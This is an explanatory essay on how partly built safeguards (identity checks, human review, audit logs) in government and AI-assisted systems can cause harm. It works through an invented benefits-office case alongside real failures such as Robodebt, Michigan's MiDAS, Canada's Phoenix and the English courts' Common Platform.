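# Risks of partly built safeguards in deployed AI and digital systems

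## What a partly built safeguard is

A partly built safeguard is a check that an organisation's procedures treat as working although it lacks some parts or connections, or does not yet cover some users or cases. The check might be a video call that confirms who someone is, a second reader for automated decisions, or a record of what the software did. Organisations often start using a digital system before such checks are finished, and staff then follow written instructions that describe the finished version. This makes protection weaker than planned, and the unfinished check may also cause failures that would not have happened if the procedure had never relied on it.

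A safeguard, in the broad sense, is any technical or human check meant to prevent, detect, limit or correct harm from a system, such as a password or a supervisor who reads letters before they go out. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the word more narrowly because it focuses on information security, but its definition still includes management rules and personnel security as well as technical features.

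An assumed capability is something the writers of a procedure took for granted, such as a video link, whether or not it exists. Coverage is the share of relevant cases that a safeguard reaches. If an office sends 100 refusals in a day and a caseworker reads 60 of them, coverage is 60%. A fallback is the route a case takes when staff cannot carry out the normal check. A silent failure is one that gives no signal to the people who rely on the safeguard. An audit log is an organisation's record of who or what took each action and when, kept so that people can reconstruct events later. Washington University in St. Louis' *Audit and Accountability* lists monitoring, analysis, investigation and reporting among the uses of such records.

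### One claim in a benefits office

The following case is invented, but real offices are moving towards something like it. Code for America (2026), a US nonprofit that works on public services, announced in May that it and the AI company Anthropic were designing and piloting tools for benefits caseworkers.

Rosa, a bakery worker whose employer has cut her hours, applies for food aid at a county office. The office uses an AI assistant, a program built on a large language model, to read her application and payslips and draft a decision. The written procedure requires three safeguards. An officer must confirm Rosa's identity in a video call before anyone decides the claim. A caseworker must read every refusal before the office sends it. This is human review, in which a person checks an automated output or decision before or after it takes effect. A log must record every document the assistant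 opens, every figure it enters and every change a person makes.

Rosa qualifies for the aid, but the assistant treats her four-weekly payslip as a weekly one, overstates her income fourfold, and drafts a refusal. When all three safeguards work, the mistake takes a few minutes to fix. She passes the video check, the caseworker opens the payslip and corrects the figure, and the log records both the error and the correction.

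Now suppose nobody has built the video link, but the assistant still follows instructions taken from the written procedure. After fourteen days it finds no identity check on file and drafts a letter closing Rosa's claim because she missed a call, although no one could have offered her one. If the link is partly built, calls work only on recent phones, which gives the check a coverage of perhaps 85%, and Rosa's phone is old. If there is a fallback, such as a counter appointment, she loses an afternoon. Otherwise her claim closes as before, except that managers can now point to thousands of successful calls. If the link is built but not connected to the benefits file, she completes the call and the officer confirms her identity in the video supplier's system, but the file isn't updated and the closing letter still goes out. The supplier's figures show a successful check, so the people who could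 repair the fault have no sign of it.

Something close to the first version happened in Arizona, with no AI involved. ProPublica reported that Charisma Garcia, a mother of two, needed an interview to complete her application for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. For weeks she rang the agency and got a recording. She then queued before sunrise at an office, where a guard told her the agency was not doing interviews in person. The agency had laid off about 160 eligibility specialists the summer before. More than 400,000 Arizonans left the programme in less than a year, but the state was also applying stricter rules. The caseload figures do not show how many people no longer qualified and how many could not get an interview.

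Human review can fail in other ways. If there is no reviewer in post, the refusal goes out the same evening. Rosa is wrongly refused, as she would have been in an office that never promised review, but she may now also believe that a person has looked at her payslips and that an appeal is hopeless. In the partly built version, a caseworker reads the refusal but sees only the assistant's summary of her weekly income, the income limit and the result. The arithmetic is correct, so the caseworker approves the refusal, which now has an officer's name on it. In the unconnected version, the caseworker opens the payslip, sees the error and marks the claim for payment, but the mailing software takes its letters straight from the assistant's drafts, so Rosa receives a refusal while the caseworker believes the money is on its way.

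How much of this review real offices can staff is unclear. Michigan's health department uses an AI case reader on SNAP claims. In States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), a department spokesperson says that eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions, and a senior official says that staff can review only a fairly small number of cases by hand. Both statements can be true. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil-liberties group, wants to see the evidence that the tool works, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an IT manager at the federal Agriculture Department as saying that the government no longer has the resources for a human in the loop. He was talking about AI agents and IT work in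 general, not about benefit decisions.

If Rosa appeals and there is no log, the appeals officer sees an income figure with no record of its source and asks her to prove her earnings again. A partly built log can hurt someone else. Suppose it records what staff do but not what the assistant does, and the only entry on the day of the mistake is from a caseworker who opened the file to update an address. The appeals officer then concludes that this caseworker typed in the wrong income. A log can also be complete but held by a supplier who deletes entries after 30 days. If Rosa's appeal reaches the office on day 40, the record of the mistake is already gone.

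Some of these failures only remove protection. Without a reviewer, an error gets through that a reviewer might have caught. Others could not happen without the unfinished safeguard, or at least a procedure written as though it were finished. For example, Rosa's claim closes because of a call that could not be made, and a caseworker takes the blame for a software error. There is a formal argument that partial protection can be worse than none for reasons like these. Staff who notice a gap usually improvise a workaround, an unofficial or temporary procedure for getting past a missing or obstructive function. An officer might tick "identity confirmed" for claimants she recognises, which helps Rosa but also hides the gap from managers.

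### Absent, badly designed, removed or evaded

An office may know that it lacks a check. Politico reported in October 2026 that Missouri had no automatic way to verify who has a medical condition that prevents them from working (quoted in Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026). The state needs that information for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The gap may well hurt people, but officials who know about it can plan a fallback, and no later step relies on a result from the missing check.

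A check can also be complete but badly designed. MiDAS, which Michigan began using in 2013 to automate its unemployment cases, flagged any discrepancy in a claimant's data, however small, as fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond. States Newsroom reported that the state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the resulting fraud cases and found that 93% involved no fraud. The rule was fully built, and applying it to more cases would have led to more false findings of fraud.

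Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the standard example of a safeguard that officials removed. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) describes the change. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients declared with tax-office data and passed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year to compliance officers. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for exact payment dates. Under Robodebt, software spread the income an employer had reported evenly over the fortnights of the period. If someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings, averaging over the year made it appear that they had earned A$500 in every fortnight of unemployment. The department asked recipients to explain such discrepancies online,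 and the system raised a debt if it received no explanation that it accepted. The predicted savings depended on keeping officers out of the process, and staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

The people running Robodebt knew that the officer's check was gone because removing it was the plan, whereas everyone in Rosa's office believes that someone is reading the refusals. But Robodebt also had a partly built safeguard. The department relied on recipients' own replies instead of the officer's check, but only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, and the department was writing to former recipients at whatever address it still held. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

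Robodebt also involved deliberate evasion of a safeguard. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside check on government departments, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was operating within the law. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation and that this was serious corrupt conduct. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the income averaging broke social security law, and the government later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

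In practice, these cases differ in their remedies. MiDAS needed a different rule, and Robodebt needed its officers back. A partly built check needs to be finished. Until then, it needs a procedure that acknowledges the gap and gives people like Rosa another way to complete the process.

### Why systems go live before their checks

Legislators set deadlines before anyone knows how long the checks will take to build. A 2025 US law requires most states to verify, from January 2027, that many adults on Medicaid are working, studying or volunteering. Pradhan and Liss (2026), in *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*, reported experts' complaint that the detailed federal rules came after states had spent months working on their computer systems, and upended that work. At the end of October Louisiana still did not know how to verify who was enrolled in school.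 In November the administration offered a grace period. Until 30 June 2027, states may test and improve their systems without cutting people off for noncompliance (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). About a dozen states had said by the end of the month that they would use the grace period, according to the Associated Press' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa, whose start date was 1 December, declined.

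The grace period resembles a staged release, in which an organisation puts a system into use in steps and checks each step before taking the next. But the grace period ends in July whether or not Louisiana can verify a student. The deadline is therefore not a release condition, which is a stated test that a system must pass before it goes live or expands.

Savings already counted in a budget also put pressure on managers to launch a system before its safeguards are finished. Canada's government expected its Phoenix pay system to save about C$70 million a year from 2016–17, largely by replacing some 1,200 posts for pay advisers, who processed pay and corrected errors, with 550 posts at a central office. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that IBM, the contractor, put the cost at C$274 million against an approved C$155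 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives in charge deferred or dropped more than 100 pay functions, planning to add them after all 101 departments had moved over. In June 2015 they cancelled the only pilot, because the system had major defects and a later pilot would have delayed the launch. The fallback plan was ready less than two weeks before the first departments switched, and nobody tested it. On one payday in April 2017, about 51% of employees had errors in their pay. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* reports that in January 2026 the department cut about three years from the schedule for Phoenix's successor, partly to avoid the cost of running two pay systems at once.

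A threatened penalty has much the same effect as a saving already counted in a budget. According to Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, the 2025 US law will make most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more cover up to 15% of benefit costs, and Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already bought AI tools that flag problem cases. The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments but, as States Newsroom noted from a Brookings Institution analysis, leaves out applicants whom the state wrongly turns away. The penalty therefore gives a state a financial reason to finish the checks that catch overpayments, but not the check that would catch Rosa's refusal.

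Missing connections often result from different people building the two ends. Liss and Pradhan (2026) report in *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* that states are paying Deloitte and other contractors to alter their eligibility systems. A firm that supplies a video link can fulfil its contract without connecting the link to a case file run by another firm, because that connection may be in neither firm's contract. The agency's own staff may be unable to spot the problem. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for the first year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked.

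Some partly built safeguards are pilots that were expanded. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, staff did by hand what software would later do, so the pilot could show little about the software. A limited release followed, and its last part covered about 1,000 people. In September 2016, without properly evaluating the pilot, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of files its officers had formerly reviewed in a year. Staff can use workarounds to fix problems in a thousand cases, but a pilot that succeeds that way is weak evidence of how a system will handle twenty times as many every week.

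### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether unfinished safeguards cause harm of their own, and each has a weakness. Theory can show that such harm is possible but not how common it is. Hospital safety investigations and official inquiries, including those into the criminal courts' Common Platform in England and Wales, can reconstruct a failure step by step, but they start from cases that went wrong. Before-and-after studies measure what changed when a system went live, but they also pick up the effects of other changes at the time. Content-moderation records from online platforms cover enormous numbers of decisions, in categories chosen by the companies or their regulators. Randomised trials give the cleanest estimate of what a check does, but usually for a narrow task. Developers' documents and surveys record which safeguards organisations say they have, but not how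 much those safeguards cover. Incident reports are the most direct source on AI assistants and agents, but they are most likely to miss silent failures, because someone has to notice an incident before reporting it.

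## How a partly built safeguard can cause harm in theory

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) gives the best-known picture of layered protection, comparing a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice, such as an alarm or a supervisor, has holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. According to Reason, a hole in a single slice does not normally cause a bad outcome. Taken literally, the comparison makes a partly built safeguard a slice with many holes, which may stop few hazards but cannot create new ones.

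A partly built safeguard causes harm of its own only if it changes something else, such as how carefully people look, what they know, or what the next step does. Reason's account allows for this. He distinguishes active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with a system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers introduced earlier and that may lie dormant for years. His examples of latent conditions include untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures. People act on an untrustworthy alarm, so it does more than leave a gap in the defences.

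Old figures from nuclear power suggest that bad instructions cause at least as much trouble as failure to follow them. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, cites an industry analysis that identified 387 root causes in 180 significant events at nuclear plants. Deficient procedures or documentation made up about 22% of the root causes, and failure to follow procedures about 8%. The larger category covers much more than instructions that assume a missing check, so it doesn't show how common that fault was.

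### People relax their own checks

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at operators who monitor automatic controls in industrial plants. Even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators also monitor a control system poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some managers make operators log readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

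People can sensibly relax once a safeguard is finished. A caseworker who no longer re-adds figures that a reliable program has checked can spend the time on harder cases. But if only part of the safeguard exists, relaxing as much as the finished version would justify can cause harm.

Suppose that caseworkers on their own catch a share q₀ of the errors in draft decisions. The office adds an automatic check that catches a share s. Caseworkers now look less hard, and their own catch rate falls to q₁. An error reaches a claimant only if the check misses it, which happens to a share 1 − s, and the caseworker then misses it too, which happens to a share 1 − q₁ of what is left. The office was better off without the check when

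(1 − s)(1 − q₁) > 1 − q₀

Suppose caseworkers working alone catch 60% of errors (q₀ = 0.6). A new check stops 40% of errors (s = 0.4), but it makes caseworkers less attentive, so they catch only 20% of the errors that reach them (q₁ = 0.2). Out of 100 errors, caseworkers alone let 40 through. With the check, 60 errors reach the caseworkers, who catch 12 and let 48 through. The same number of errors gets through with or without the check when s equals (q₀ − q₁)/(1 − q₁), which is 0.5 here.

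| Situation | Check catches | Caseworkers catch | Errors that get through, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic check | – | 60% | 40 |
| Partly built check, same care as before | 40% | 60% | 24 |
| Partly built check, less care | 40% | 20% | 48 |
| Break-even check, less care | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Finished check, less care | 90% | 20% | 8 |

Caseworkers in this office can cause harm without being lazy. If the written procedure says a check catches 90% of errors, caseworkers who believe it can review less carefully and still expect only 8 errors in 100 to get through. If the check actually catches only 40%, the same behaviour does harm. These numbers are invented, and measuring how far reviewers' own accuracy falls requires a randomised trial.

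The formula also assumes independence, meaning that an error the check has missed is no harder for a caseworker to spot than any other error. That is often false, since a blurred payslip can cause both the software and the caseworker to miss an error. If caseworkers catch only 10% of the errors that get past the check, 54 get through instead of 48. In the extreme case, they catch only errors that the check has also caught, so 60 get through and the break-even point rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Correlation can also help, for example if caseworkers are good at spotting errors about unusual family circumstances that the software misses. But even if the two never catch the same error, together they catch 40 plus 20, which is no more than the 60 that caseworkers caught alone. The partly built check therefore cannot be an improvement at these catch rates, however the errors are correlated.

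People relax in the same way when the extra protection is other people. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards may produce less security, partly because each guard leaves the work to the others. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation. In it, security fell because some of the new recruits were infiltrators. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse, but did not make security fall by itself. That counts somewhat against the reliance model, in which relaxation alone is enough to cause harm. However, the simulated administrators notice when security drops and keep hiring to close the gap, which an office that never measures its errors cannot do.

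A safeguard may also make the people who decide whether to use a system less careful. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and found that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The algorithm itself then receives less scrutiny because human review has been promised. In Green's example, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in the scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk posed by criminal defendants. The court still let judges use the scores in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and saw a list of the concerns about the tool. Green thinks the court should have examined the quality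 of the program instead.

In the reliance model, q₀ should therefore include all the care an institution would take without the safeguard, including refusing to buy the system. Green infers the effect from the wording of policies and the reasoning of one court. A count of agencies that adopted an algorithm only because a rule required human review would be stronger evidence. Green adds that such policies shift blame from agency leaders to frontline reviewers, who have little power over the system. If so, agency leaders have less reason to finish the safeguard, though they are the ones who could.

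### Silent failure delays discovery

The total harm from a fault depends on how long it lasts as well as how many people it affects each day, and less noticeable faults usually last longer. If a fault blocks 50 claims on a Monday morning, someone will probably call in the supplier by the afternoon. A fault that wrongly closes five claims a week without alerting anyone will close 260 in a year.

Automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Alarms help because people are bad at watching for rare events, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has stopped working.

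Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* explains in general terms why this is dangerous. Anyone or anything that controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and its current state, and feedback that keeps the model up to date. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the real state. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979, operators saw a signal that a valve had moved when it had not, because the designers had connected the signal to the valve's power supply rather than to its position.

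An office can make the same mistake with a case file by treating the entry "identity check requested" as proof that an officer rang the claimant. The entry records only the request. Partly built safeguards are especially prone to this mistake because the statistics usually come from the part that exists. For example, a video supplier can count failed calls but cannot count the people nobody called.

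Extra layers can also make faults harder to see. James Reason argued in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. A single mistake rarely does damage in such a system, so staff notice few of the weaknesses building up in it.

People may come to accept a gap in a safeguard even when everyone knows about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, expecting to find that managers had broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the records instead showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making procedure. Engineers knew about the problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. They made repeated fixes, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the flaw as an acceptable risk. The engineers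 had advised against launching below 53°F, but Challenger lifted off at 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her as writing that engineers and managers had developed a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". NASA had evidence of trouble and learned to discount it. A benefits office that has run for a year without its video link could do the same with much less evidence of trouble. Each month without a scandal makes the missing check seem unnecessary, but claimants who gave up may never have complained.

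### Later steps depend on a step that never happened

Rosa's claim closed because a program treated an empty field as a missed call. Suppose the case file allows only "yes" or "no" for whether a claimant passed the identity check. It then has no place to record that nobody offered the check, and a programmer has to decide how the software treats a blank. If a blank counts as no, honest claimants lose their claims, and if it counts as yes, the office pays people whom nobody has identified. In both cases the next step works as its designer intended. Adding a third answer, "not done", would take little work, but only someone who expects the check to be missing will think to ask for it.

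Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) makes a similar point about software in general. Programs cause losses by doing what their developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe, and rarely by failing as a pump does. Most software-related losses come from wrong or incomplete requirements. Her earlier paper gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which flew a different path from the Ariane 4 but kept the same software in its inertial reference system. Leveson calls it asynchronous evolution when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. A partly built safeguard has this problem from the start, because its procedure is in place before its equipment.

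Putting the steps in the right order is not enough to prevent this. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England in which a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The water had to be flowing whenever the catalyst started, so the software had to open the water valve first. But if the program sends that command and moves straight on to the catalyst, the command may have had no effect and the water may not be flowing. It is safer to wait for a reading that shows water in the pipe. For the same reason, the program that drafts Rosa's closing letter should wait for a record that an officer offered her a call.

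How far the damage spreads depends on coupling, a term the sociologist Perrow used in *Normal Accidents*. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others. Perrow combined this with interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. He argued that in a system with both features, accidents are inevitable and the usual precautions may create new kinds of accident by adding complexity.

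*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells Perrow's case of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium inside the reactor as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. That safeguard was finished, so the case supports only the broader claim that safeguards can cause accidents. Chernobyl is closer to a partly built safeguard, because tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Reason notes that the test plan required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling.

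Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy, or duplicate protection, adds complexity. They think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a way to make a system safer, while designers can also loosen the coupling between its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. In Rosa's office, the fourteen-day deadline ties a missing call directly to a closed claim. Managers could loosen that tie without building the video link by starting the fourteen days only after an officer has offered a call.

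### Several layers share one missing part

Three checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss one error in 1,000 if they fail independently. But if all three use the same case file, and for 5% of errors that file lacks the payslip that would reveal the mistake, all three will miss those errors. If each check still independently misses 10% of the other errors, about 51 errors in 1,000 will get through. A fourth check using the same file would reduce that only to about 50.

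Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it was the first of Sagan's reasons why extra guards might backfire. Ghaffarzadegan explains it with aircraft engines. Each extra engine makes total engine failure less likely, but makes it more likely that at least one engine will catch fire and bring the plane down. In the simulation, every new guard was a possible infiltrator and the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed. Security rose at first as administrators hired more guards, then fell before it reached the target. The administrators responded by hiring still more guards, which reduced security further.

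The part that coordinates the layers can also be the weak point. Leveson reports that NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

Layers of protection sometimes depend on the same budget. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, the site of a disastrous gas leak in 1984, had many defences. According to Leveson, poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and some, such as refrigeration, were switched off. A diagram of the plant would have shown separate defences, although the same shortage of money was weakening several of them.

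Responsibility can also be the missing part. A Milstar satellite was lost because the software for its launch vehicle used wrong data from a load tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because everyone assumed that someone else was doing it. Leveson also describes a steelworks where a signal meant to tell transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. Rosa's video supplier and the firm that runs her case file could easily be in the same position.

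Managers may not see this from a list of their safeguards, because the list gives the number of layers but leaves out what the layers have in common. Reason observed that senior decision-makers often blame a bad safety record on careless operators, and support that view by listing the safety devices and procedures already in place.

### Incomplete records pass for proof

An appeals officer wants to know whether the AI assistant changed Rosa's income figure. Before checking the log, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. The log has no entry for such a change. In this example, entries may be missing from the log but are never false.

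The value of that silence depends on how complete the log is. Imagine 1,000 cases like this one, in 500 of which the assistant did change the figure. If the log records 99% of changes, 495 of the 500 have an entry and 5 do not. The officer's case is one of the 505 without an entry, so the chance that the assistant changed the figure is 5 in 505, or about 1%. If the log records only 60% of changes, 200 of the 500 have no entry, and the chance is 200 in 700, or about 29%. In general, if the event has a prior probability p and the log records a share r of such events, the probability that it happened despite the missing entry is

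p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The mistake does more damage when other evidence supports Rosa's account. Suppose her own copies of her payslips had already made the officer 90% sure that the assistant was at fault. If the log records 60% of changes, finding no entry should lower that figure to 78%. An officer who believes that the log records 99% will lower it to 8% and reject an account that is probably true. British courts made a similar mistake when they convicted sub-postmasters partly on incomplete records from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

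An average figure for completeness can mislead. A log might record 99% of what happens in an office and still miss every action by the assistant. For the officer's question, r is then zero, and the missing entry leaves the probability at 50%. Such a log also shifts suspicion onto the staff whose actions it does record, like the caseworker who updated Rosa's address.

A second log helps only if it has its own source. If there is a 50% chance that a change was made and a log records 60% of changes, finding no entry lowers that chance to about 29%. Finding no entry in a second, independent log with the same coverage lowers it to about 14%. If both logs copy the same feed, it stays at 29%.

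An incomplete log is still better than no log if it is read correctly, since 29% is more informative than 50%. The harm comes from treating the log as complete. An officer with no log would know she had no record to rely on, and might ask the caseworker what happened or ask the supplier for its own records.

### When some protection is better than none

Most safety measures have developed piece by piece, and it seems unlikely that they mostly did harm along the way. Dulac and colleagues point out that the space shuttle flew with over 3,000 waivers, which allowed flights despite potential problems that had been found but not fully resolved. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories. Dulac and colleagues argue that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if operators had to remove all uncertainty before using them. The shuttle's record also supports caution,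 since NASA lost two shuttles with their crews.

Bunn made a similar reply to Sagan's argument about guards in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He reported some evidence that bad side effects had already appeared at American nuclear plants. But he held that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. He noted that Sagan acknowledged this.

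The arithmetic of the reliance model gives the objection considerable support. Without the check, caseworkers catch 60% of errors, so 40 in 100 get through. Adding a check that catches 40% of errors cuts that number to 24 if caseworkers take as much care as before. The check does net harm only if it causes caseworkers to catch less than a third of the errors that still reach them.

Staff can also make up for what a system lacks. Reason counted how people adapt to changing events among the most important safeguards in organisations with unusually good safety records, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues respond that these organisations are poor guides to more complex systems, because their staff know almost everything technical about the work and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. A benefits office whose AI assistant, video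 link and case file come from three different firms may have neither advantage.

The objection holds when people know where the gaps are, take as much care there as they did before, and have a fallback that works. Knowing where the gaps are can make a large difference by itself. Suppose the check catches 90% of errors in the cases it reaches, but reaches only 44% of cases, which gives the overall figure of 40%. If caseworkers cannot tell which cases it has reached, they relax on all of them and 48 errors in 100 get through. If the software and coverage stay the same but every file shows whether the check has run, caseworkers can relax on the checked files and keep up their old catch rate of 60% on the rest. About 26 errors in 100 then get through.

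Staying as careful as before is hard. Green cites research that found automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. A memo asking caseworkers to stay alert is therefore unlikely to be enough. They may need time set aside for the unchecked files, or to see the payslip before the assistant's answer.

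The program closed Rosa's claim automatically, so even a careful caseworker who knew that the video link was missing would have needed another way to confirm her identity, such as a counter appointment. The program would also have had to accept the result. A fallback like this has to be tested before launch. Nobody tested the fallback plan for Canada's Phoenix pay system before it launched, so that plan was also a partly built safeguard.

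## Official inquiries into government systems

Rosa lost her claim because a record was missing. In the criminal courts of England and Wales, a missing message instead meant that an action that should have been taken was not. Audits, a High Court judgment and a public inquiry have reconstructed that failure and others like it, sometimes identifying the day someone first raised the problem.

### Court orders that never arrived

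In September 2020 the courts began moving to Common Platform, a case management system. Staff record the result of a hearing, and the software emails the agencies that have to act on it, such as the one that fits a defendant's electronic tag. Between June 2021 and August 2022 the system failed to send 3,011 important notifications, about 1% of the total, because it could not handle the volume. These figures come from *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

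HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts, reviewed all 3,011 cases and identified 367 in which it thought the failure could have affected the outcome. It found disruption to the criminal justice process in about 84 of these (23%). In 35 cases, someone who should have been wearing a tag did not have one.

HMCTS chose the 367 because they looked harmful, so the 23% overstates the chance that a lost notification does damage. That chance is nearer 3% (84 of 3,011), and about 0.03% of all important notifications in the period led to known disruption. Both lower figures assume that HMCTS sorted the cases correctly and that the other 2,644 did no harm.

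Under the procedure, recording an order counted as sending it. A court clerk could see the order in the case record, but an agency that received no email would not know there was an order to ask about. The clerk was in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, whose control panel light showed that a valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed.

In December 2020, an interim evaluation at Derby, the first site to use the system, concluded that it was generally working as expected, but the evaluators recorded a concern that notifications might not always reach other agencies. HMCTS decided to roll the system out nationally in February 2021, when it had only this limited evaluation of one site. The rollout began in March, two months before the last of the 19 trial sites started using the system. HMCTS therefore knew of the risk six months before the first of the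 missing notifications, but did not discover the failures until September 2022.

HMCTS had also set conditions for rolling the system out nationally. Service to court users was not to suffer, and the system had to work as expected with few temporary processes. But HMCTS did not say how it would judge whether these conditions had been met. A usable condition would have needed a figure, such as the share of test notifications that other agencies confirmed receiving. An internal review later found that new parts of the software had no exit criteria to meet before release, and that the people involved were concentrating on adding features and knew little about their quality.

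The temporary processes show what can happen when no pass mark is set. HMCTS planned four temporary processes to bridge gaps between the new system and the old ones. By the end of October 2022 it had registered more than 200, along with 250 workarounds, and 50 of these were still active. A stated limit, such as ten, would have forced managers to stop or explain why they were carrying on.

When Common Platform could not handle a case, staff had to eject it and type it into the older system. HMCTS had expected this only in exceptional circumstances, but in December 2021 it found that courts were ejecting a large proportion of cases. A new offence committed during a suspended sentence, for example, could force staff to eject a case. If the case had several defendants, staff had to re-enter the details of every defendant and every past hearing.

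Court staff also had to do more of the checking themselves, because Common Platform had fewer quality assurance steps than the systems it replaced. Clerks had to record the results of complex cases live in court and check their own high-risk orders, such as bail orders, while managing the rest of the hearing. Some courts listed fewer cases to make time for this. Clerks who were still catching up on the previous case had little chance to check whether an email had been sent.

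HMCTS reacted much faster to faults that people could see. It stopped the rollout because of slow screens within about a month of the launch at Derby, and stopped it nationally from August 2021 to March 2022. Notifications were going missing in the same period, but HMCTS did not discover this during seven months of work on the system's performance. Even when faults were visible, staff had trouble getting a response. HMCTS wanted specific examples before it would investigate, and court staff said they had little time to write them up.

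The pressure to continue was partly financial. HMCTS expected Common Platform to provide a quarter of the gross savings from a £1.3 billion reform programme. It was also trying to finish the rollout by December 2021. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, said that the decision to go ahead without sufficient assurance had put avoidable pressure on the courts at a critical time. His criticism is fair given the chronology, but there is no comparable count of lost orders for the older systems, so it does not show that Common Platform lost more than they did.

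### Accusations that people did not see

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, had a partly built safeguard as well as a badly designed fraud rule. People had ten days to answer a fraud notice, but the agency put many of these notices in online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. The software could then record fraud against anyone who did not answer, and it did not distinguish people who had no defence from people who had never seen the notice.

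An interviewee in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) said that people who got no notice took more than a year to find out what was going on. When they asked the unemployment agency to reopen their cases, it contested every request.

In principle, an appeal would have caught the mistakes, but the appeals process reached only about 7% of the cases. Michigan Public (2017) published the state's final count, which covers fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 involving 49,910 people. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, and in another 62,784 the person had not appealed. Some people who got the notice may have decided not to appeal, but people who had not heard of the decision could not appeal it. The notice and the appeal were nominally separate safeguards, but both failed if the message went unread.

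The state published several error rates as its reviews went on. The Associated Press reported the first, the agency announced the second, and the third comes from the final count.

| Fraud cases reviewed | Number | Found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review (January 2017) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Flagged by computer, with some staff involvement (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer, final review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |

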